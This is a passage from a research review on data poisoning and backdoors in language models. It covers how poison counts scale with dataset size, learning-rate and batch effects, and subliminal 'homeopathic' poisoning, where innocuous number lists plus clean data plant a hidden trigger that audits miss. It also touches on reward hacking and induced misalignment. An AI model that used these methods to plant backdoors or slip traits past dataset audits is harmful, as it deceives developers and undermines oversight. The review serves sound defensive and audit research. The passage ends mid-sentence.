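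| Dataset size n | Poisoned examples for 80% ASR, by the formula | Share of the dataset | Poisoned examples needed at a fixed rate of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% | 320 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 0.037% | 3,200 |
| 1 billion | 43 | 0.0000043% | 32 million |

The formula underestimates how many poisoned examples are needed. The measured thresholds were between 50 and 90, but at 50 examples the formula already gives an ASR of 95% to 97% for the three dataset sizes in the experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the published average error of 0.008, or less than one percentage point. The fit is therefore useful for showing that the curve is almost flat in n, but not for estimating the threshold itself. The formula for the Llama runs is also nearly flat, reaching 80% success at about 30 examples for n = 1,000 and 34 for n = 100,000. It limits success to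 86%, however much poison the dataset contains, although the model described above complied with 96% of triggered requests.

There is also a question of whether the dependence on n is real. The researchers kept the simplest formula that contained the poison count, the dataset size and ASR together. A rule like that favours formulas in which n plays some part, even if its true effect is zero. They did settle on a formula without n for their experiments with Pythia, where they found no dependence on the size of the dataset at all. (That formula reaches 80% at N ≈ 3, so N there presumably counts whole poisoned batches and not single examples.)

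Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they studied. Changing the range, leaving out some of the runs or allowing the search different mathematical operations could each have led to another equation. Suppose the threshold for the German backdoor is 32 at n = 1,000. At n = 100,000, it would be 37 under the published formula, 53 if it grew in proportion to log n, and 58 if it grew as n to the power 0.13, the fastest growth the measured thresholds allow. The data can't distinguish these curves because the measured range is 40 examples wide.

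The three formulas diverge more for larger datasets, but not by enough to help a defender much. At a billion examples, ten thousand times more than in any dataset in the experiment, the published formula gives 43 poisoned examples, growth with log n gives 96 and the power law gives about 190. A fixed rate would require 32 million. The evidence can't establish that the count grows as log log n, but the practical conclusion is the same under all three formulas.

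The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the setup. The constant counts come from one model, one behaviour and one choice of training settings. For GPT-3.5, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved the threshold more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples, even where poison made up nearly half of the data. Clean data did not prevent that backdoor but helped keep it tied to its trigger. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the planted behaviour usually also appeared on inputs without the trigger.

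## Why a fixed number of examples can be enough

A language model learns from a document by adjusting its predictions for the contexts in that document. If the trigger is a rare string that appears in no clean document, only the poisoned documents show what comes after it, and adding more clean text does not contradict them.

A common phrase would make a much weaker trigger. Suppose an attacker picks a phrase that already occurs in 10,000 clean documents and adds 250 poisoned ones. A model that predicts well will learn that the planted behaviour follows the phrase about 2.4% of the time. Doubling the corpus doubles the clean occurrences and roughly halves that share. If the trigger is a string that occurs nowhere else, every document containing it is poisoned, whatever the size of the corpus. On this view, the poisoning rate that matters is the poisoned share of the documents containing the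 trigger, rather than of the whole corpus.

The argument does not rule out that clean data weakens the planted association. A model stores everything it learns in the same weights, so an update on clean text can disturb weights that also carry the association. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both effects could slowly wear the association away, and a larger corpus gives them more time to do so.

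### A toy model of learning and forgetting

A toy model, which is only an illustration and not a published result, shows how learning and forgetting combine. Suppose that each poisoned example adds one unit to the strength of the association and that each clean step shrinks the strength by a small fraction d. If N poisoned examples arrive at even intervals over T steps, the strength just after the last one is

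S = (1 − e^(−dT)) / (1 − e^(−dT/N))

When dT is small, hardly anything fades during the run, so S is about N. This is a count law. When dT is large, S is about N/(dT), provided that little fades between one poisoned example and the next. This is a rate law, because N/T is the number of poisoned examples per step. Only examples from roughly the last 1/d steps still contribute, and a longer run with the same N has fewer poisoned examples in those steps.

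The table gives the strength for 250 poisoned examples in a short run and in one 20 times longer. It also gives how many poisoned examples the longer run would need to match the short run's strength, and the exponent a that this implies.

| Fraction lost per step (d) | Strength, 10,000 steps | Strength, 200,000 steps | Examples needed in the longer run | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 249 | 227 | 274 | 0.03 |
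| 0.00001 | 238 | 109 | 549 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 158 | 13 | 3,157 | 0.85 |

If only the poisoning rate mattered, the longer training run would require 5,000 poisoned examples. The middle row is plausible, since a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1 shrink weights by a fraction of 0.00001 per step.

The measured thresholds limit d. In the toy model, the number of examples needed for a given strength is proportional to dT/(1 − e^(−dT)). The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 needed between 50 and 90 examples at every dataset size, so its threshold rose by a factor of at most 1.8 between 1,000 and 100,000 steps. That requires d to be below about 0.000013, so at least half the association would survive 50,000 clean steps. The pretraining runs allow a much larger d. For a model of fixed size, where the corpus grew only fourfold, dT could have been as high as 3.8 in the longest runs, which would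 have left only about 2% of what the model learned from the first poisoned documents by the end of training.

The toy model also shows how scaling up could hide a dependence on the rate. The strength depends on d and T only through their product. If a larger model trains for 20 times as many steps and forgets 20 times more slowly, dT is unchanged, and 250 examples produce the same strength in both models. The threshold would look constant along the Chinchilla line, although adding clean data to either model alone would raise it.

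A steady gain in strength can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of the planted behaviour after the trigger start at −10 and that each poisoned example adds 0.05. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.7% after 100 examples, 50% after 200 and 92% after 250. An attack can therefore fail at 100 documents and work at 250 without anything special happening in between. The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* had a similarly abrupt threshold. Near it, whether a run installed the backdoor depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss. The poison count affected whether the backdoor installed but not how strong it was afterwards.

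### Mixing experiments with Pythia

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at how poison and clean data combine by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with some of the data poisoned. They could continue the original run because the Pythia developers had published the model's saved states and training code. They planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, a more specific change than making it produce gibberish.

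One set of runs lasted 300 steps, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, and the curves for different poisoning rates overlapped, even though the models had seen very different amounts of clean data by the same poison count. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, a run at 5% reaches its 300th poisoned sequence after about 6 steps, while a run at 0.1% takes about 293.

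This is good evidence against the simplest form of the rate hypothesis, in which success depends on the current share of poison in the data. It is weak evidence about slow forgetting, because 300 steps are only 0.2% of Pythia's full training run. Even with d at 0.0001, the value in the table that came close to a rate law, the association would lose at most 3% of its strength in 300 steps, so the curves would have overlapped almost as well.

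The researchers also varied the amount of clean data that came before the poison. They took versions of the model from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on up to ten batches entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. Because the learning rate normally falls during pretraining, the researchers held it at the same low value for all three. With the original learning rates, the number of batches was roughly the same, although the results for the earliest version were noisier.

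A model that had trained on four times as much clean text was no harder to poison. This is built into the toy model, where clean steps can't shrink an association that doesn't exist yet. But the experiment shows that a model late in pretraining can still learn a new behaviour from a few updates.

The results were different for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests, 20 poisoned examples were enough if they came at the beginning but not if they came after the harmless instructions. When the poisoned examples came at the end, fewer were needed with 1,000 examples in total than with 10,000. Earlier clean data thus seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, which the toy model can't explain. The researchers had no good explanation either, but suggested that the harmless examples moved the weights to a place from which the poisoned behaviour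 was harder to reach.

The fully poisoned batches had little effect on normal behaviour. Clean accuracy did not change, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, and one poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests.

### Batch density and learning rate

The toy model counts examples, but a language model's weights change only once per batch. To find out whether the number of poisoned examples or the number of poisoned batches matters, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch. They also varied whether a poisoned batch appeared at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

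For a given density of poisoned sequences within the poisoned batches, the attack needed the same number of poisoned sequences regardless of how often those batches came. At higher densities it needed more. One hypothesis is that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. These steps can presumably have clean steps between them, because poisoned batches separated by four clean ones worked as well as an unbroken series.

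The number of steps doesn't fully explain the result, since the denser batches reached the same ASR in slightly fewer steps. The additional sequences in a dense batch helped, but each helped less than it would have in a batch of its own, probably because training averages the gradients over a batch. Five hundred sequences that all train the model to make the same switch to German move the weights in much the same direction as one hundred do. Common optimisers also rescale each update, so a larger gradient does not produce a proportionally larger step.

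The effect appeared only when batches were full of poisoned sequences. In the sparser runs, the curves for different rates overlapped even though the same number of poisoned sequences was spread over very different numbers of updates. Both results make sense if the gain from a batch is proportional to its number of poisoned sequences when that number is small, then levels off. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a web corpus would stay in the proportional range. The leveling off matters more in fine-tuning, where an attacker who supplies a whole block of data might fill several batches.

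The learning rate had a larger effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples with the German backdoor and varied the learning-rate multiplier, which customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can set. Reaching an attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama also required more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

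If each example's contribution were proportional to the learning rate, a sixteenfold reduction in the rate would have raised the threshold from 20 to 320. The threshold actually rose by a factor of 4.5, close to the square root of 16. The toy model's assumption of a fixed gain per example is therefore too crude for updates of very different sizes.

The direction of the effect still helps distinguish a rate law from a count law. A lower learning rate should reduce both what a model gains from a poisoned example and what it forgets in a clean step. Under a rate law, the two reductions would cancel, because the strength would be the gain per example divided by the loss per step, multiplied by the poisoning rate. Under a count law, the model forgets little, so reduced forgetting can't make up for the smaller gain and the attacker needs more examples. The fine-tuning runs did need more examples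 at lower learning rates, as one would expect from runs of only 1,000 steps.

A falling learning rate also gives late poison less weight than early poison. Souly and colleagues repeated some Llama runs with a learning rate that declined steadily. Poison scattered through the data worked about as well as it had with a constant learning rate, but poison placed at the end was much less effective. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining too, so how much a document contributes depends on its position.

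### How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact

Research on memorisation gives a separate check on the toy model, because it measures how much a model learns from repeated text and how quickly it forgets it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo, an open family of language models, and inserted passages about invented entities. The model trained on a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, and then on ordinary data for 1,500 steps. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the right answers throughout.

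The first exposure raised the log-probability of the answer the most, and each later exposure raised it by a roughly constant amount. The gain was about the same whether the model had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Both findings agree with the toy model, and the second also agrees with the Pythia result that earlier clean text did not make a model harder to poison.

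In the toy model, the association loses the same fraction of its strength at every step. Chang and colleagues instead found that the retained share of the gain fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. For most measures, each tenfold increase in steps erased about a fifth to a quarter of the original gain, so forgetting was quick at first and slower later.

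If the same poisoned examples are spread over a training run ten times as long, the effect of each has ten times as long to fade and loses a further fifth to a quarter of its original gain. The number of poisoned examples needed would rise, but by much less than tenfold, until the effects of the oldest examples had faded completely.

Chang and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate when a model would forget a fact. For repeated passages in a model with 7 billion parameters, at a checkpoint halfway between the early and late ones, the estimate was about 100 billion tokens. They call this the learnability threshold and argue that a model can never accumulate a fact if the gap between exposures is longer. In the largest model of the 72 pretraining runs, 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens come about one billion tokens apart, well within the threshold. But the whole run is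 longer than the threshold, so if it applied to a backdoor, the earliest poisoned documents would have stopped contributing by the end. The estimate is only a rough guide because it is extrapolated from about 6 billion tokens of observed forgetting.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each exposure, but the estimated time until it completely forgot what it had learned fell to about 3 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may therefore depend on the developer's batch size, which the 2025 experiments did not vary in pretraining from scratch.

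Other studies varied the number of exposures. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, for training sequences that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the data, the share that models reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models with 360 million parameters on documents that paraphrased invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was around chance for facts the models had never been shown and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

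Gaber and colleagues provide indirect support for the intuition that clean text doesn't erase what a model has learned about a rare trigger. In a model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language helped the model recall it in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. When they trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, they found no transfer at all. This suggests that what a model learns about one set of tokens can stay almost entirely separate from what it learns about another. However, the experiment measured whether training in one language helps recall in the other, not whether it erases anything.

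*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general rule that only the number of copies matters. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into a pretraining corpus, each between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens containing the same insertions. The poisoning study could vary corpus size for a given model size only over a fourfold range, and only for its two smaller models. On nearly all the tasks in *Hubble*, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised less at the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can protect sensitive data by diluting it in a larger corpus.

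Their texts differ from a backdoor in ways that could explain the conflict. Many of the insertions were ordinary English, with names, phrases and subjects that also occur in clean documents. A model that learns a person's birthplace from a biography must distinguish it from thousands of other birthplaces, and every further biography may interfere. A trigger that occurs nowhere else has no similar text to interfere with it. Most insertions were also exact copies, whereas the poisoned documents had the same trigger but different text. Chang and colleagues found that models forgot repeated passages faster than paraphrased ones.

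The conflict could also be smaller than it looks, because the experiments measured different things. Wei and colleagues measured graded quantities, such as the probability of a passage, which would reveal a modest dilution effect. The 72 poisoning runs used only three poison counts, so their final results could have missed it.

Increasing model size has the opposite effect. At 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Hubble* memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task and needed fewer copies. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model and, in most comparisons, had a longer estimated time to complete forgetting. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports earlier work in which larger models memorised examples after fewer observations and forgot less.

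These results support the possibility that the effects of dilution and model size cancel each other out when training data grows in proportion to model size, as it does along the Chinchilla line. If so, a small model trained on a very large corpus might be harder to attack than the 250-document figure suggests. Such a cancellation can't explain the flat result in GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, because the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold. But even the largest fine-tuning set had only 100,000 short questions and answers, far less text than a pretraining corpus.

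### Theories of rate and trigger strength

Mathematical work on backdoors has mostly studied how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoning rate. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) try to explain the near-constant poison count with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction and gives it the other class's label. α is the trigger's strength, which in an image would correspond to how visible the added pattern is.

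Their classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) decides the class. The vector w gives the linear part, and the neuron responds quadratically to the input along the direction u. If β is fixed at zero, the classifier is linear, which approximates a network whose internal features do not change during training. If u lines up with the trigger and β is learned during training, the neuron can become a dedicated trigger detector. Seddik and Seddik call this feature learning.

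In the linear case, the poison tilts w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so the tilt pushes it towards the wrong class by an amount proportional to πα². For this amount to stay constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, the poison produces a curvature β proportional to πα². The neuron multiplies this by the square of the trigger, so the push is proportional to πα⁴, and α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). A poisoning rate 100 times lower requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. In both cases, clean accuracy does not change at first order in π, so accuracy tests are of little use for detecting the poison.

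Numerical experiments matched the two exponents, but they stayed close to the theory's assumptions. In their main test on the three image collections, Seddik and Seddik drew 10,000 artificial points from bell-shaped distributions with the average and spread of each class, rather than using the images themselves. Their poisoning rates ran from 1% to 36%, while the lowest successful rate in the pretraining runs was 0.00016%. Seddik and Seddik also report that a neural network needed weaker triggers when its features could change during training than when they were frozen.

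Seddik and Seddik's theory explains why lowering the poisoning rate weakens an attack less than a linear model suggests, which fits the experiments, but it does not derive a constant count. They go too far in describing the result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding that the number of poisoned documents does not grow with the corpus. The theory describes a model fitted to unlimited data, so it includes neither the size of the dataset nor a count of poisoned documents. In the theory, success with a trigger of fixed strength still falls as the rate falls. The poisoning rate dropped by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest Chinchilla-optimal models. Under the theory, offsetting that drop would take a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, yet the pretraining runs used the same trigger throughout.

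It's also unclear what strength means for text. An attacker can vary the brightness of a pattern in an image, but a string is either in the prompt or not. Rarity may be the nearest equivalent, since a rare string stands out from clean text more than a common one.

An attacker can't always make up for a low rate with a stronger trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied a case in which the attacker can choose any trigger strength for the training data but has to use a fixed one against the finished model. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera with a sticker, for example, can't make the sticker arbitrarily large. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, they show that the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

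sensitivity = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C do not depend on α. Sensitivity rises with α at first, peaks and then declines. Poisoned examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that training has little reason to adjust for them. An image-recognition network trained with 5% poison showed the same peak.

Their formula also implies that sensitivity depends on the poisoning rate. At low rates, A and C are both proportional to the rate, so the highest sensitivity an attacker can reach by choosing the best training trigger is proportional to the square root of the rate. A rate one hundred times lower therefore leaves the classifier a tenth as sensitive. Flynn and colleagues derived this for models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, much as it does along the Chinchilla line. In their linear setting, growing the two together does not remove the dependence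 on the rate.

The same analysis does support the intuition about rare triggers. Flynn and colleagues found that an attack works best when the trigger points in the direction in which clean data varies least, because the clean examples then do little to counteract the trigger's effect on the classifier. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same, although they write the opposite in the accompanying text, that attacks are easier in directions with large variation.

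## When added clean data strengthens the poison

Under the rate hypothesis, adding clean data weakens an attack, and under the count hypothesis it makes no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases that fit neither, which they report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* and the full paper, *Homeopathic Learning*. They started with poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves, mixed in clean examples of the same kind, and got a working backdoor. In the formula N* = c · nᵃ, this amounts to a negative a over part of the range.

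### Number lists that carry a hidden trait

In the main experiment, none of the poisoned examples shows the planted behaviour. The design relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. For example, in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from another model with that preference.

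Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. These prompts all contained the same first name, which was the trigger. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so no German word entered the training data. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked them ordinary questions.

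A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists lowered the poisoning rate from 100% to 4.8%, but the model then answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't.

The extra gradient steps in the runs with more clean data don't explain the result. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. The trigger was also necessary, since removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%.

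### Reward hacking, bird names and digits

Reward hacking means gaming the measure that grades a task instead of doing the task well. A model trained on such answers may start to misbehave in other ways too. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model connects it with the request and behaves normally otherwise. According to Anthropic, the prompts that elicit the behaviour most strongly before training also work best as inoculation.

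Clarke and colleagues used an inoculation prompt as the trigger. Their poisoned examples were harmless tasks with reward-hacking answers, and their clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary assistant prompt. After training on poison alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When poison made up 20% of the mixture, the rate was 15.7% with the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% with the ordinary prompt. With a similar prompt that the model had not seen in training, 9.5% of answers were misaligned, so the backdoor was not very precise.

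The third experiment used archaic bird names from an 1838 book, which can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona in general. The researchers put the trigger name in front of 600 requests answered with archaic names, then added up to 20,000 clean requests with other user names and bird names still in use. The persona appeared in 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the trigger name without clean data, and in 71.9% with all 20,000 clean requests. Another language model judged the answers, and the true rates are probably lower. The researchers checked 220 answers from a second model that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in only about 55%.

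The digit experiment shows that the effect can occur outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. Every training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. Before the researchers added clean images of 0 to 4, the patch made the network mistake 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. When they added 9,000 such images to the training set, the patch made it mistake 60.5%.

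Every digit run lasted 1,500 steps, so adding clean images cut the number of times the network trained on each poisoned image from about 38 to about 8. The backdoor still became stronger. Adding the same number of clean images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered its success rate to 6.2%.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also held the size of the training set fixed and varied the poisoned share:

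| Experiment | Examples in total | Planted behaviour, all poisoned | Planted behaviour, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | 30,000 | 0% | 58.7%, at 30% poisoned |
| Reward hacking (Qwen3-8B) | 970 | 6.7% | 15.7%, at 20% and 27% poisoned |
| Bird names (Gemma-3-4b-it, a 4-billion-parameter model) | 5,000 | at most 4.9% | 47.8%, at 8% poisoned |

Replacing a clean example with a poisoned one raises both the poison count and the poisoning rate. Under both hypotheses, a dataset made entirely of poison should therefore have at least as strong an effect as any mixture. But in the reward-hacking experiment, 194 poisoned examples had more effect than 970. The exact poisoning rate at which the effect peaks is uncertain, since a second set of number-list runs gave only 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35%.

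### How clean data shifts the credit to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalizing large weights. Their model has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. Let t be the part of the trait that training attributes to the task, and g the part it attributes to the trigger.

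A poisoned example contains both features and shows the full trait, so the fit is best when t + g = 1. A clean example of the same task contains only the task feature and shows no trait, so the fit is best when t = 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt. The constant a sets the penalty for linking the trait to the task, and c sets the penalty for linking it to the trigger. These are different from the a and c in the threshold formula. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c because a network represents a whole type of task more strongly than a single name, so a smaller change to its weights can link the trait to the task.

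Setting the derivatives to zero gives (a + q·n_c)·t = c·g, and from this

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Ordinary questions contain the trigger but not the number task, so g determines how strongly the trait appears in conversation. The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credit to the task (t) | Credit to the trigger (g) |
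|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Without clean data, the trigger and the task explain the trait in the poisoned examples equally well, but the penalty for attributing it to the trigger is 30 times as large. The model therefore attributes the trait almost entirely to the task, and using twenty times as much poison doesn't change the split. Adding 5,000 clean examples makes the task the worse explanation, because it would predict the trait in examples that don't have it. Even with unlimited clean data, g can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed.

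The models' internal activations support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved them in the direction that the German instruction itself produces. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the activations had moved 100 units on prompts with the trigger name and 51 on prompts with other names, both small shifts. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the activations had moved 600 units with the trigger name and only about 30 without it.

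The regression fits other results less well. With q = 1, it predicts that the best mixture is half poison. The measured peaks were at 30% to 35% poison, which would require a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, a low value for prompts built from the same templates. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the poison's effect. But in a variant with a misaligned teacher model, 4,743 poisoned lists with 95,257 clean ones gave 70% misaligned answers, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. The regression can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from poison alone once there were about 50,000 poisoned lists.

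### Unrelated, contrasting and opposing examples

The effect of clean data depends on what it shares with the poison, and unrelated text shares neither its task nor its trigger. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers fell to 0%. Matching mattered less in the reward-hacking experiment, where closely matched data gave 15.7% misaligned answers, general instructions 9.7% and maths problems 6.0%. Souly and colleagues found that unrelated text barely changes the strength of backdoors that work without help from clean data.

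Unrelated clean text can still make a backdoor more precise by confining it to the trigger. A dataset of risky financial advice on its own made Qwen3-8B give misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time, whatever the prompt. When the researchers added a meaningless tag to the advice as a trigger and mixed in 30,000 general instructions, the model gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time with the tag and at most 4% without it.

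Contrasting examples have the same task as the poison but no trigger. They produced the large increases in poison strength described above, and closer matches to the poison strengthened it more. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same species as the archaic ones gave a persona rate of 60%, compared with 40% for other names from the 1838 book.

Contrasting examples also make a backdoor more precise. In the digit experiment, a network trained without clean images of 0 to 4 classified 83.5% of those digits as 7 even when they had no patch, and adding the clean images removed this error. The agent backdoor in *SilentCall* stayed tied to its trigger only when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also used contrasting examples, in the form of refusals matched to their poisoned requests.

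Adding more clean data can eventually stop helping the attacker. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the models from two runs answered in German 10% and 24% of the time. With 200,000 clean lists, the rates were 0% and 2%. The decline began when batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, training in batches of 64 or fewer produced no German answers. With 1,500 poisoned lists, though, the backdoor survived even 400,000 clean ones. The limit seems specific to poison as faint as this, since GPT-3.5 learned its German backdoor with fewer than one poisoned example per thousand batches.

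Opposing examples, which pair the trigger or the behaviour itself with a correct response, weaken the attack because they directly contradict the poison. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that good answers under an inoculation prompt can reduce the bad behaviour the prompt elicits, although the exact prompt remains a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that opposing examples can also weaken a backdoor that a model has already learned.

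The regression extends easily to examples that contain the trigger but not the trait, although Clarke and colleagues don't apply it to them. If 5,000 such examples are added to the 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the credit to the trigger falls from 0.76 to 0.43, because half the examples containing the trigger now lack the trait. These opposing examples should do less for precision, since they all contain the trigger. Some researchers who design attacks do make a backdoor more precise by adding normal answers to prompts that contain only part of the trigger, so that the model learns to ignore partial matches.

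Whether an example is contrasting or opposing also depends on the poison. A clean number list contrasts with poisoned lists that have a trigger, but it opposes poisoned lists without one, because the same kind of prompt then leads to different answers. This opposition may be why, in earlier work cited in *Homeopathic Learning*, replacing a quarter of the data with lists from an ordinary model nearly stopped a trait from passing between models.

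### Limits and consequences for audits

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small models fine-tuned on datasets they built. They did not test pretraining or larger language models, and nearly all their language-model runs trained only a small add-on to the weights. When they trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, the model learned the German backdoor but then lost it in six of nine runs. The model never learned the backdoor when they used plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimiser that developers normally use.

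The effect also requires poison that is weak by itself. The risky financial advice worked without clean data, and adding some produced no homeopathic learning. Web corpora are probably far from these experimental conditions too, because they already contain plenty of ordinary text of the same kind as almost any poisoned document, so more clean text would add little contrast. The results therefore give little reason to expect a negative exponent in pretraining, though they are a good reason not to extrapolate from small fine-tuning sets in which poison is a large share.

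*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that gives a model a hidden preference when prompts mention a certain subject. It reports that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and concludes that the percentage matters rather than the count. That comparison alone can't establish the conclusion, because the effect may already have levelled off at 2,000 poisoned examples. Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor by rewarding it. In Zhang's *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a nearly dormant backdoor from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

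A poison count or poisoning rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the surrounding data. A developer who audits a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a test model on it alone could miss the poison. In the number-list experiment, such an audit of the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found no German answers, and a filter for suspicious text would have found only numbers. The same problem could arise without an attacker when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of them has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the contrasting data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising the templates and tags that identify each source before mixing the data, but they have not tested whether this works.

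## Other behaviours and other model sizes

The figure of 250 documents is for one behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker might want to plant something harder to learn, such as a hidden loyalty or a harmful action by a software agent, in a much larger model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that harder behaviours need more poison, sometimes far more. The evidence on model size is less consistent.

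### Opinions shifted without a trigger

An attacker may also poison a model without a backdoor, for example to make it prefer one company to its rival in every conversation. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. For each of three pairs of rival companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

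The researchers scored each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference should score about 50%, and the models trained on clean data scored 52% to 55%.

Graf and colleagues grouped their results by poisoning rate. If the rate determined the effect, 0.001% poison should have moved every model by about the same amount. Instead, it raised the score by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. But a constant rate also means 20 times as many poisoned tokens in the largest model, because its corpus is 20 times as big. Multiplying each rate by the size of the corpus gives the number of poisoned tokens in each run. This calculation is not in the paper, but sorting the runs by its result puts the effects in a much clearer order:

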